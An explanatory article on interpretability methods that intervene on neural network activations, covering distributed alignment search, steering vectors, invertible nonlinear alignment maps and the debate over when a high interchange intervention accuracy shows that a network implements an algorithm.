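# Nonlinear and manifold-aware interventions on neural network activations

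## What is an intervention on activations, and when is a linear one not enough?

Nonlinear and manifold-aware interventions change what a neural network computes partway through, either to find out how the network represents something or to alter its output. Older and more common techniques assume that a network encodes each concept along a straight line or in a flat subspace within the space of its internal states. The newer ones allow a concept's values to lie on a curve, or in an arrangement that no flat subspace captures.

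A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer's internal state is a list of numbers called an activation. Language models process text as a sequence of word fragments (tokens), so they have one activation for every layer and token position. In the small language model GPT-2 small, an activation has 768 numbers and can be treated as a vector, or a point in 768-dimensional space. GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. In a transformer, each block of layers adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream, which passes from block to block. Most of the interventions below change the residual stream after a given block.

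The simplest way to look for a concept in an activation is to train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the activation's values. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the network uses it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes claims about the formation of a representation from claims about its use. Testing whether the network uses a representation requires an intervention, which means changing the activation during a run, letting the remaining layers compute from the changed value, and observing the output.

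### Swapping values between two inputs

One way to intervene on an activation is to replace part of it with the value that part takes when the same network runs on a different input. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The input being processed is the base input, and the one that supplies the replacement is the source input.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) illustrates the idea with a network small enough to work through by hand. The task is logical AND, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network rotates its two inputs, taken as a point in the plane, by 20 degrees to get hidden values $h_1$ and $h_2$, and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero. It gets all four cases right. Does it implement the obvious algorithm, which stores each input in its own variable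 and then combines the two?

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable in the algorithm changes it from 0 to 1, so the output changes to "true". In the network, suppose that $h_1$ represents the first variable. The base activation is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source activation is (0.60, 1.28), so swapping $h_1$ gives (0.60, 0.94). The sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, so the output is "false". The network and the algorithm therefore disagree under this intervention, although they agree on every ordinary input.

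The problem is the choice of coordinates. Rotating both activations back by 20 degrees gives (0, 1) and (1, 1) again, with one input in each coordinate. Replacing the first coordinate of (0, 1) with that of (1, 1) and rotating forward gives the activation (0.60, 1.28). The output value is now 0.08, which is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

Causal abstraction is the general form of this comparison. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's variables under which matching interventions have matching effects. Intervening on the network and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose this as an account of what it means for any system, including a brain,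 to implement a computation. They acknowledge that someone still has to decide which translations are admissible. A rotation is a modest choice, and most of the methods in this report allow a wider range of translations.

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, and the space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Geiger, Wu and their co-authors introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the rotation by training. The researcher first fixes a layer, an algorithm, one variable in that algorithm and a number $k$ of dimensions. Then:

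1. Run the network on the base and source inputs and record the two activations, $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the space without stretching it.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the output with what the algorithm outputs after the same swap, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch.

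The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. Only $R$ changes. Lee and colleagues write the edited activation in one line:

$$h' = R^{\top}\left[(I - \Pi)\,R\,h_b + \Pi\,R\,h_s\right]$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Pi$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. Equivalently, $h' = h_b + QQ^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$, where the $k$ columns of $Q$ are the directions that $R$ sends to those first $k$ coordinates. The method therefore moves the base activation towards the source only within a $k$-dimensional flat subspace, and leaves the component orthogonal to that subspace unchanged.

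The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\,N'(b,s) = A'(b,s)\,\right]$$

$D$ is the set of base and source pairs, $N'$ is the network's output after the swap, $A'$ is the algorithm's output after the swap, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

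The method's first real test was a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the two pairs have the same relation, both equal or both unequal. Geiger and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network on it and asked whether the network computes the two equality relations as intermediate steps. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. The best alignment they could find by brute-force search over groups of individual neurons reached 0.60. A rival algorithm, whose only variable stores the identity of the first object, stayed at about 0.50, which is chance. (These figures are for the pairs used in training the rotation.)

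An IIA of 1.00 is possible even when a network doesn't encode the variable itself. A second experiment aligned BERT, an older language model, with an algorithm for judging whether one sentence entails another, where the two sentences differ by a single word. The IIA was again perfect for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. But a further rotation, trained inside the subspace already found, split that subspace almost completely into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of 0.98. BERT had stored the two words separately, and swapping both also swaps the relation between them. The same test on the equality network gave chance results, so that network does seem to encode the relation itself.

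Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found a related effect in GPT-2 small fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They applied DAS to the residual stream at each of the 12 layers, with a 256-dimensional subspace. Up to layer 4 they could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the model had not started adding. The algorithm whose variable is the final sum still scored perfectly at every layer, including these, because any subspace that carries enough of the input to determine the answer will pass a test for the answer. The middle layers gave the most informative results. Partial sums got intermediate scores there, and the network appeared to be in different states for different inputs.

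### Steering by adding a vector

Unlike an interchange intervention, steering doesn't need a source input or an algorithm. The researcher adds a multiple of a vector $v$ to the activation, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Often $v$ is the difference between activations on contrasting inputs. The idea goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, in which king minus queen came out close to man minus woman. A well-known recent example is a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Pushing the activation along it made the model write about the bridge.

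The justification for this is the linear representation hypothesis. One way to formalize it, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) sets out, is that the activation is a plain sum of vectors, one for each concept present:

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

If an activation is a sum of concept vectors, replacing one concept with another means subtracting its vector and adding the other's, and the same change works whatever else is in the sum. The evidence for this is mixed. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of analogies like "man is to king as woman is to queen" on one test and under 30% on a larger one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the strong claim that every feature is a direction is almost certainly false for transformer language models,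 but that directions approximate some features well enough to be useful.

Steering assumes that a concept's values lie along a line, so that adding the same vector moves the activation from each value to the next. DAS with $k$ above 1 assumes less, only that the values lie in a flat subspace, in any shape. A linear method can therefore fail because the values don't lie along a line, which affects steering, or because they don't lie in a flat subspace, which affects both methods. Researchers have often called both failures "nonlinear".

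### Values on a curve inside a flat subspace

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected the resulting points. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each appeared in order around a circle.

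A circle lies in a plane, which is a flat subspace. In a footnote, Engels and colleagues say that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

Suppose, as an idealization, that the twelve months sit evenly around a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0) and May at 120 degrees, which is the point (−0.5, 0.87). An interchange intervention on the whole plane, with January as the base and May as the source, moves the activation exactly to May and leaves whatever the network encodes in other dimensions unchanged. With $k = 1$, swapping only the horizontal coordinate gives (−0.5, 0), which has half the proper length and points towards July instead of May.

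Now try to go from January to May in a straight line. Halfway along is the average of the two points, (0.25, 0.43), and its length is

$$\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.43^2} = 0.5$$

If activations for the months lie on a unit circle, the midpoint between two of them falls inside the circle, where no month puts the activation. Its distance from the centre is $\cos(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two months. This distance is 0.97 for neighbouring months, a negligible error, but zero for January and July, so their midpoint contains no information about the month.

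A fixed steering vector does worse, because moving around a circle requires a different vector from each starting point. The vector from January to May, four months later, is (−1.5, 0.87). Adding it to May gives (−2, 1.73) instead of September, which is at (−0.5, −0.87). The result is more than two and a half times too long and points between May and June.

Activations on natural inputs generally fill only a curved, lower-dimensional region of the space, called the activation manifold. An edited activation unlike any that natural inputs produce, such as the midpoint between January and May, is off-manifold. How much damage this does has to be measured, because it depends on how later layers use the activation. The midpoint has the right angle for March, so if later layers depended only on the angle, they would treat it as March despite its short length. Experiments that steer models between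 weekdays along straight and curved paths have since examined the effect of leaving the manifold.

### A variable that no subspace isolates

The second kind of failure is more serious because a larger $k$ does not fix it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and a variable $V$ is their XOR. Then $V$ is 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs of points have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so any weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ also has the same average over both pairs. A linear probe, which thresholds such a sum, therefore cannot separate the two pairs.

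A linear swap also fails if the aim is to change $V$ and leave $a$ alone (the network may use $a$ for something else). With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), $V$ is 1 on both, so swapping $V$ should change nothing. But swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), where $V$ is 0. Swapping the whole plane always transfers the right $V$, but it also transfers $a$.

That leaves the slanted directions, of which the most promising is the difference $a - b$. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 0), swapping along that direction gives the off-manifold point (0.5, −0.5). The result then depends on how the later layers compute $V$. If they compute $|a - b|$, the result is 1, which is correct. If they compute $a + b - 2ab$, it is 0.5, which is neither 0 nor 1. The two formulas agree on all four natural points, so the researcher can't tell from the network's ordinary behaviour which one it uses. Even when the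 result is correct, the swap has changed $a$ from 0 to 0.5.

A nonlinear map avoids this problem. It can re-express $(a, b)$ as $(a, V)$, which is reversible because $a$ and $V$ together determine $b$. In the new coordinates, the base (0, 1) stays (0, 1) and the source (1, 1) becomes (1, 0). Replacing the base's $V$ with the source's gives (0, 0), which maps back to $a = 0$, $b = 0$. The swap changes $V$ from 1 to 0 and leaves $a$ unchanged. In this report, a "nonlinear code" is an encoding in which no linear subspace isolates the concept's value but some nonlinear change of coordinates does.

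Geiger, Harding and Icard build a circuit of this kind for the hierarchical equality task. One of its variables records whether the first pair match, and the other records the final answer. Neither variable alone records whether the second pair match, but one can recover this by checking whether the two stored values agree. A suitable translation turns this circuit exactly into the textbook algorithm, which has one variable for each pair. Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the textbook algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation gives full control over the missing variable. But they doubt that this explains much, because an explanation should help predict what the system will do on new inputs, and a translation foreign to the way the system works gives little reason to expect that.

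### Do pretrained language models contain nonlinear codes?

Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can learn a nonlinear representation, storing a token's position in the magnitude of a vector rather than its direction. In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that there was no known example of a causal variable realized by a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, and a 2026 revision of their paper keeps the sentence. They describe the weekday circles as features that are multi-dimensional but linear.

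The September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists counterexamples to linear representation in pretrained language models, including circles for days and months and spirals for numbers. The survey counts a concept as linear when it has a direction, whereas Geiger, Harding and Icard count it as linear when it has a subspace. Circles and spirals of this sort fit inside a few dimensions, so they are linear in the second sense, like the months above. A representation of the token "an" in GPT-2 Large, which the survey labels "centroid affinity", is harder to place, but the entry describes only its geometry and reports no interchange intervention.

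The most direct new evidence comes from a competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a contest in which teams tried to locate variables inside language models, scored by IIA. One team, Hirlimann and colleagues, submitted two extensions of DAS. The first puts the rotated activation through a tanh function, which squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The second adds a small neural network as well. These are the scores on Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, averaged over layers and datasets:

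| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 | 53 | not submitted |
| Position of the right answer (multiple choice) | 77 | not submitted | 81 |
| Answer token (multiple choice) | 94 | not submitted | 95 |

The 12-point gain on the country variable is large, and the flat result on the carried digit shows that the extra machinery does not raise every score. But it is doubtful that the gains reveal a nonlinear code. Arad and colleagues note that the small network is used only during training, and the improvement could come from finding a better linear subspace. The more expressive version also did about as well as the simpler one, though one would expect it to do better if it had captured structure that the simpler one could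 not express. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls to rule out that the method learned the variable instead of finding it.

The lack of confirmed examples of nonlinearly encoded variables is also only weak evidence that they don't exist. Nearly all the work that has located variables in language models searched only with linear maps, so it was unlikely to find any. Searching with more flexible maps doesn't by itself solve this, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a map with no restrictions can match practically any network to any algorithm.

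Even a method limited to a rotation can appear to find structure that the network never learned. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random, untrained weights, which perform the equality task at chance. With small hidden layers, the method correctly found nothing. With hidden layers orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, IIA rose above chance, because such a large random space contains some directions that happen to push the output the right way. They took this as evidence that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure, a conclusion that the small networks support better than the large ones. A curved or learned map has far more freedom than a rotation, so every method that follows raises the question of how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the method.

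## Can an invertible neural network replace the rotation in distributed alignment search?

DAS can use any alignment map that has an exact inverse and can be trained by gradient descent. It needs the inverse because the later layers process activations in the network's original coordinates, so the researcher has to undo the map after the swap. A rotation always has an inverse, but most neural networks do not. For example, a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero turns both −1 and −2 into 0, so the original value cannot be recovered. Reversible residual networks (RevNets) and normalizing flows are designed to be invertible, so either can replace the rotation.

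### How to build a network with an exact inverse

Both designs split a vector into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and change one half at a time by an amount that depends only on the other half. A step of this kind is a coupling layer. A RevNet block consists of two:

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1)$$

$F$ and $G$ can be any functions, and in practice they are small neural networks. Neither needs an inverse of its own. The second step leaves $y_1$ alone, so anyone who has the output can compute $G(y_1)$ again and subtract it, and then do the same with $F$:

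$$x_2 = y_2 - G(y_1), \qquad x_1 = y_1 - F(x_2)$$

A deeper RevNet chains several blocks, and its inverse undoes them in reverse order. Gomez and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 to save memory during training, because a reversible network can recompute earlier activations instead of storing them.

Normalizing flows often use a coupling layer that also rescales:

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 \odot e^{s(x_1)} + t(x_1)$$

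Here $s$ and $t$ are small neural networks, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The inverse is $x_2 = (y_2 - t(y_1)) \odot e^{-s(y_1)}$, which always exists because the exponential is never zero. The next layer swaps the roles of the two halves, so both change. Flows are mainly used to turn a complicated distribution of data into a simple one, such as a bell curve. Coupling layers help with this because the factor by which they scale volume is easy to calculate. It is $e$ raised to the sum of the entries of $s(x_1)$.

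Rotations and RevNet blocks both preserve volume, but a rotation also preserves the distance between any two points. Replacing the rotation in DAS with an invertible network made of RevNet blocks adds the freedom to push neighbouring activations apart and bring distant ones together.

The intervention itself has the same steps as before. With $\varphi$ for the alignment map, and $\Pi$ again picking out the coordinates to swap, the edited activation is

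$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\left[(I - \Pi)\,\varphi(h_b) + \Pi\,\varphi(h_s)\right]$$

The researcher maps both activations through $\varphi$, swaps the chosen coordinates, and maps the result back with $\varphi^{-1}$. If $\varphi$ is a rotation, this is the DAS formula. Training works as in DAS, except that gradient descent adjusts $\varphi$ instead of the rotation.

### A worked example with XOR

Two RevNet blocks are enough for the XOR example above, in which a swap should change $V$ and leave $a$ alone. They use the following four functions, all of which a small neural network can compute exactly:

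$$F(x_2) = 2x_2, \quad G(x_1) = -2\max(0,\, x_1 - 2), \quad H(x_2) = -2|x_2|, \quad K(x_1) = x_1$$

$F$ and $H$ change the first coordinate, and $G$ and $K$ change the second. Applied in the order $F$, $G$, $H$, $K$, they move the four natural activations as follows:

| Activation $(a, b)$ | After $F$ | After $G$ | After $H$ | After $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
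| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

The last column is $(a, V)$, so $V$ now has its own coordinate. $F$ spreads the four points along the first axis, so $G$ can move one of them without moving the other three. $H$ and $K$ then make the remaining adjustments.

Take (1, 0) as the base, where $V$ is 1, and (0, 0) as the source, where $V$ is 0. They map to (1, 1) and (0, 0). Swapping the second coordinate gives (1, 0), and the inverse runs through the four functions backwards:

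1. Subtract $K(1) = 1$ from the second coordinate, which gives (1, −1).
2. Subtract $H(-1) = -2$ from the first, which gives (3, −1).
3. Subtract $G(3) = -2$ from the second, which gives (3, 1).
4. Subtract $F(1) = 2$ from the first, which gives (1, 1).

At (1, 1), $a$ is still 1 and $V$ is 0, as intended, and the network also produces the edited activation on natural inputs.

In this example I chose the four functions knowing how the activation encodes $V$.

 

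In a real network, nobody knows these functions in advance, so gradient descent has to find them from the network's outputs alone. A map flexible enough to untangle XOR can also compute XOR itself, so a successful swap no longer shows whether the map untangled XOR or computed it.

### Why some alignment map always exists

Sutter and colleagues give this worry a precise form. Their Theorem 1 concerns a network and an algorithm that meet five assumptions. For any such pair there is an invertible alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The assumptions are:

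1. One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights has this property with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that makes the remaining layers produce it. Language models can violate this in principle, because their last layer may be too narrow to rank every token first, but this seems to be rare in practice.
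4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

A small case illustrates the proof. Suppose the algorithm has one variable, the alignment map has two output coordinates, and the researcher swaps the first. By assumptions 1 and 2, each input has its own number and its own activation, so there is a map that sends the activation for input $n$ to the point $(n, n)$. Each coordinate then identifies the input, and therefore the value of any variable the algorithm computes from it.

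With input 3 as the base and input 7 as the source, the swap gives (7, 3). No input produces this point, so the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine where the inverse map should send it. The algorithm predicts an output for this pair, say "true". By assumption 3, some activation makes the later layers output "true", and because those layers are continuous, so does every activation close enough to it. The inverse map can therefore send (7, 3) to one of these activations. There are enough of them to give every pair of inputs a different one, which keeps the map invertible.

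The full proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare neurons of assumption 4 to carry information about earlier variables forward. Assumption 5 is needed for runs without a swap, because the map has no effect on them and the network must match the algorithm on its own.

The resulting map is a lookup table. Writing it down requires knowing the algorithm's answer for every pair of inputs and which activations make the later layers give each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting and point out that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned one would work on new inputs. The proof also lets the map send neighbouring activations to unrelated places. A RevNet of fixed size is a smooth function with a limited number of parameters, so it may not approximate the map in the proof well.

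The theorem has two other limits that matter for reading the experiments. It covers only swaps whose values come from running the network on actual inputs, with or without earlier swaps. Researchers use this kind of test, but the proof would not cover a stricter test that also set variables to arbitrary values, because the proof relies on being able to number all the interventions. Assumption 5 also excludes untrained networks, although the most striking experiments use them. A network that fails the task can still reach a high IIA, because IIA counts only runs with a swap. In the example above, the map can be chosen freely for every pair of different inputs, whether or not the network answers correctly on its own.

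### Three algorithms for one small network

Sutter and colleagues first tested learned maps on hierarchical equality, the task from the original DAS experiments. Each of the four objects was a vector of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons. It answered more than 99% of inputs correctly. They compared it with three algorithms that all solve the task:

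- "Both equality relations" has two variables, which record whether the objects in each pair are equal.
- "Left equality relation" has one variable, for the first pair, and computes the rest in a single step.
- "Identity of first argument" has one variable, which holds a copy of the first object.

For every algorithm and layer, they fitted three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the activation unchanged, so they only had to choose which neurons to swap, which they did with a greedy search. The linear map was the usual rotation, and the nonlinear map was a ten-layer RevNet. Training used 1,280,000 swaps, and scoring used a separate set of 10,000.

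Swapping individual neurons generally gave the lowest IIA. With a rotation, both equality algorithms scored well in the early layers and substantially worse in the third. These results alone would suggest that the network represents the equality relations in its early layers and has merged them into an answer by the third. With the RevNet, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where the variables are.

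The third layer may hold the equality relations in a nonlinear code that the rotation missed. We can't tell from the scores, because a RevNet that computed the relations itself would produce the same scores.

"Identity of first argument" stayed at about 50% with all three maps, which is chance for a true-or-false answer. This is surprising at first because the theorem does not single out any algorithm. The network seems to keep the identity of the first object, since Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 random inputs, with ten random seeds, and found no two that gave the same activation. Discarding that information would have violated assumption 2 and could have explained the result.

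A second check suggested that the RevNet had too little capacity to memorize the full training set. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it reached an IIA above 99% on those same swaps. When trained on all 1,280,000, its IIA never exceeded 55%, even on the training swaps.

The distances between activations help explain why this variable is so hard to reach. Sutter and colleagues measured the smallest distance between the activations of two different inputs. For inputs that agree on both equality relations, it fell from 0.085 before the first layer to about 0.0006 after it. For inputs that differ on at least one relation, it fell from 0.16 to 0.011. The network therefore brings inputs that the task treats alike very close together, and only tiny differences among their activations still encode the identity of the first object. A smooth map of moderate size has trouble separating these activations.

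This makes the failure at 50% more informative than it may look. A ten-layer RevNet is limited in the maps it can learn, and on this trained network it did separate the algorithms that use equality relations from the one that doesn't. However, that limit comes from the RevNet's size and training, not from a hypothesis about how networks encode variables.

Results on untrained networks show how weak that restriction is. On a network with random weights, which cannot do the task, the most complex RevNet reached an IIA above 80% for "both equality relations" in the first layer (best of five runs), whereas rotations had found nothing in small untrained networks. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

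An untrained network contains no equality relations, so the map must have supplied them. A random layer of 16 neurons preserves most of the information in a 16-number input. From that layer's activations, the RevNet can compute whether two objects are equal and store the result in the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the inverse map can turn that result into an activation that makes the random later layers give the desired answer.

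### Networks with a known algorithm

Untrained networks test for false positives, but a sceptic could reply that nobody would analyse a network that can't do its task. Sutter and colleagues also ran a test on trained networks whose algorithm they had fixed in advance. The task had six objects. The answer was "true" if the first and second pairs both matched, or if the second and third pairs both matched. Two algorithms give identical answers:

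- "And-Or-And" computes "first and second pair match" and "second and third pair match" as separate variables, and then checks whether either is true.
- "And-Or" has one variable for whether the second pair matches and another for whether the first or the third does, and then checks that both are true.

They trained one network to use And-Or-And, by performing swaps on a fixed set of neurons in its second layer during training and rewarding the outputs that And-Or-And predicts. They trained another to use And-Or in the same way. Then they froze each network and looked for both algorithms in it. These are the approximate IIA scores for the second layer:

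| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Neurons or rotation | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 1.00 | near 1.00 |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 0.75 | near 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The simple maps identified the right algorithm both times, and the RevNet could not tell the two apart. I know of no plainer

 sign of the problem in these experiments, because here the right answer is not in doubt. The test does favour the simple maps, since the training put the variables into particular neurons, where a rotation or even a plain swap of neurons will find them. A network trained to hold its variables in a nonlinear code would be the harder case.

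### Language models that cannot do the task

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification. For example, if a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the correct continuation is "Juana".

The algorithm's single variable records the order of the names. If the person named first is the giver, the pattern is ABAB and the answer is the second name. If the person named second is the giver, as in the example, the pattern is ABBA and the answer is the first name. Swapping in the variable's value from an ABAB sentence should therefore change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi", whatever names the source sentence contains.

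Sutter and colleagues intervened at the middle layer of four models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They trained each map, a RevNet, for two passes over a million swaps, exchanging half of its output coordinates in each swap. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the RevNets aligned the algorithm with all four. The alignment was perfect for all four models before training, and the 31M and 70M models had lower alignment scores after full training.

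We would expect the opposite order if IIA measured how far a model implements the algorithm. The observed order makes sense if IIA depends on how easily the map can recover the input from the activation. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models saturate late in training, so their activations concentrate along a few directions and the information the map needs becomes harder to extract.

They also followed the 410M model through training, using maps of increasing depth. The model itself starts to do the task at around step 3,000.

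| Alignment map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy and is near perfect only at the end |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| RevNet, 4 layers | High from early on, with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near perfect at every step, including before training |

The dip at step 1,000 fits the same explanation. Sutter and colleagues note that the model may then be relying on word frequency and largely ignoring context, which would leave less information about the sentence in its activations.

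In a repeat with five differently seeded versions of the 410M model, one model never learned the task. For another, the search found no good alignment even with a RevNet, a failure that Sutter and colleagues attribute to poor training of the map. On the untrained 31M model, the map's error stayed flat for thousands of steps and then suddenly dropped. The perfect score on untrained models disappears when the test sentences contain names that are absent from the training data. The Pythia experiments took only about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so an ordinary interpretability project could train maps of this kind.

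### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Rotations miss nonlinear codes, but a researcher who allows more flexible maps can no longer take a high IIA as evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Researchers must therefore trade off the map's complexity against its accuracy, and they have no principled rule for deciding how complex it should be.

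In the Pythia results, the rotation's IIA rises as the model learns the task, while the RevNet's IIA is high throughout. The rotation therefore seems to be the better guide, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. They add that the rotation's IIA is sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

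Researchers had already faced the same difficulty with probes. A simple probe may miss information that the activation contains, and a powerful one may learn to compute the answer from other information in the activation. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how much data it takes to describe the probe and its errors, but the field never settled on one. Sutter and colleagues see no general solution for alignment maps either. They recommend using rotations when there is reason to believe the variable is encoded linearly, and otherwise explicitly weighing accuracy against complexity.

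The map depth a network requires for perfect IIA may be more useful than the IIA of any single map. On the 410M model, this depth falls from about eight layers to one as the model learns the task. Running only the eight-layer map would not reveal this real change in the network. Measuring depth still doesn't give a yes-or-no answer, because someone has to decide how much depth is too much.

### Are the permitted maps part of the claim?

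The theorem looks less damaging under the definition of implementation that Geiger and colleagues propose in their account of computational explanation. They define implementation relative to a class $\mathcal{C}$ of permitted translations, which might contain only linear functions, all invertible functions, or something in between. The claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete without a choice of $\mathcal{C}$, such as rotations. The theorem shows that the claim is empty when $\mathcal{C}$ contains every invertible function, but it doesn't make the claim about rotations any less informative.

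Philosophers have long debated this kind of problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational states, then almost any object implements almost any computation. Many philosophers hoped to block the argument with stricter conditions, above all that the system would also have behaved correctly if circumstances had been different. Interchange interventions test that condition, and Theorem 1 shows that it is not enough by itself if the mapping is unrestricted.

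Geiger and colleagues also describe a drawback of a permissive $\mathcal{C}$: a translation changes what counts as an intervention. Under a rotation, setting a variable still means moving the activation within a flat subspace, but under a more complicated translation, it can mean changing how the system computes. In their circuit for hierarchical equality, described earlier, holding the first pair's variable at "equal" means fixing one component and also replacing the function of the component that records the final answer, so that it now compares the second pair. Such an operation reveals little about how the circuit normally runs.

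They also adopt three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property: the part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. An untrained Pythia model meets the first condition for the pattern of names, since a RevNet can recover the pattern from its activations. It fails the second because it does not perform the task. On this account, a perfect IIA on an untrained model is not evidence of a representation.

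With this reply, the difficulty becomes choosing $\mathcal{C}$. One argument for linear maps is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activation, so the next layer can easily use information that a linear map can read. Neuroscientists often rely on the same argument when they compare brain recordings with computational models, but some now consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, and others consider them needlessly restrictive. Geiger and colleagues leave $\mathcal{C}$ open and say that the choice should depend on what one wants from an explanation. But the definition offers no protection if a researcher picks $\mathcal{C}$ after seeing which maps give a high IIA.

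### Which differences between maps matter?

Some of the flexibility of a nonlinear alignment map has no effect on the intervention. Suppose the map produces two blocks of coordinates, $u$, which the researcher swaps, and $v$, which stays. Now apply an invertible function $D_1$ to $u$ and another, $D_2$, to $v$. The swap replaces the base input's $D_1(u_b)$ with the source input's $D_1(u_s)$, and undoing $D_1$ and $D_2$ gives $(u_s, v_b)$. This is the same result as without $D_1$ and $D_2$, so the edited activation is identical, however complicated they are.

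A rotation followed by any such function is therefore no more expressive than the rotation alone. This includes a function like tanh applied to each coordinate separately, if the method undoes it exactly after the swap. All the extra power of a RevNet comes from mixing the two blocks, as $F$ and $G$ do in the XOR example by making each coordinate's new value depend on the other.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove a general version of this. They start from a representation divided into blocks, with one high-level concept computed from each block, and a causal abstraction that links the two levels. They prove that an invertible change of coordinates preserves every abstraction of this form if and only if it consists of a change within blocks followed by any reordering of the coordinates, as long as one keeps track of where each block's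 coordinates went.

Their counterexample again uses XOR, written $\oplus$. Take two binary variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each in its own block, and replace them with $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$, so the intervention no longer sets a variable to a fixed value, because the value depends on the current state. Recovering $x_1$ also takes both new coordinates, so the two concepts no longer have separate blocks.

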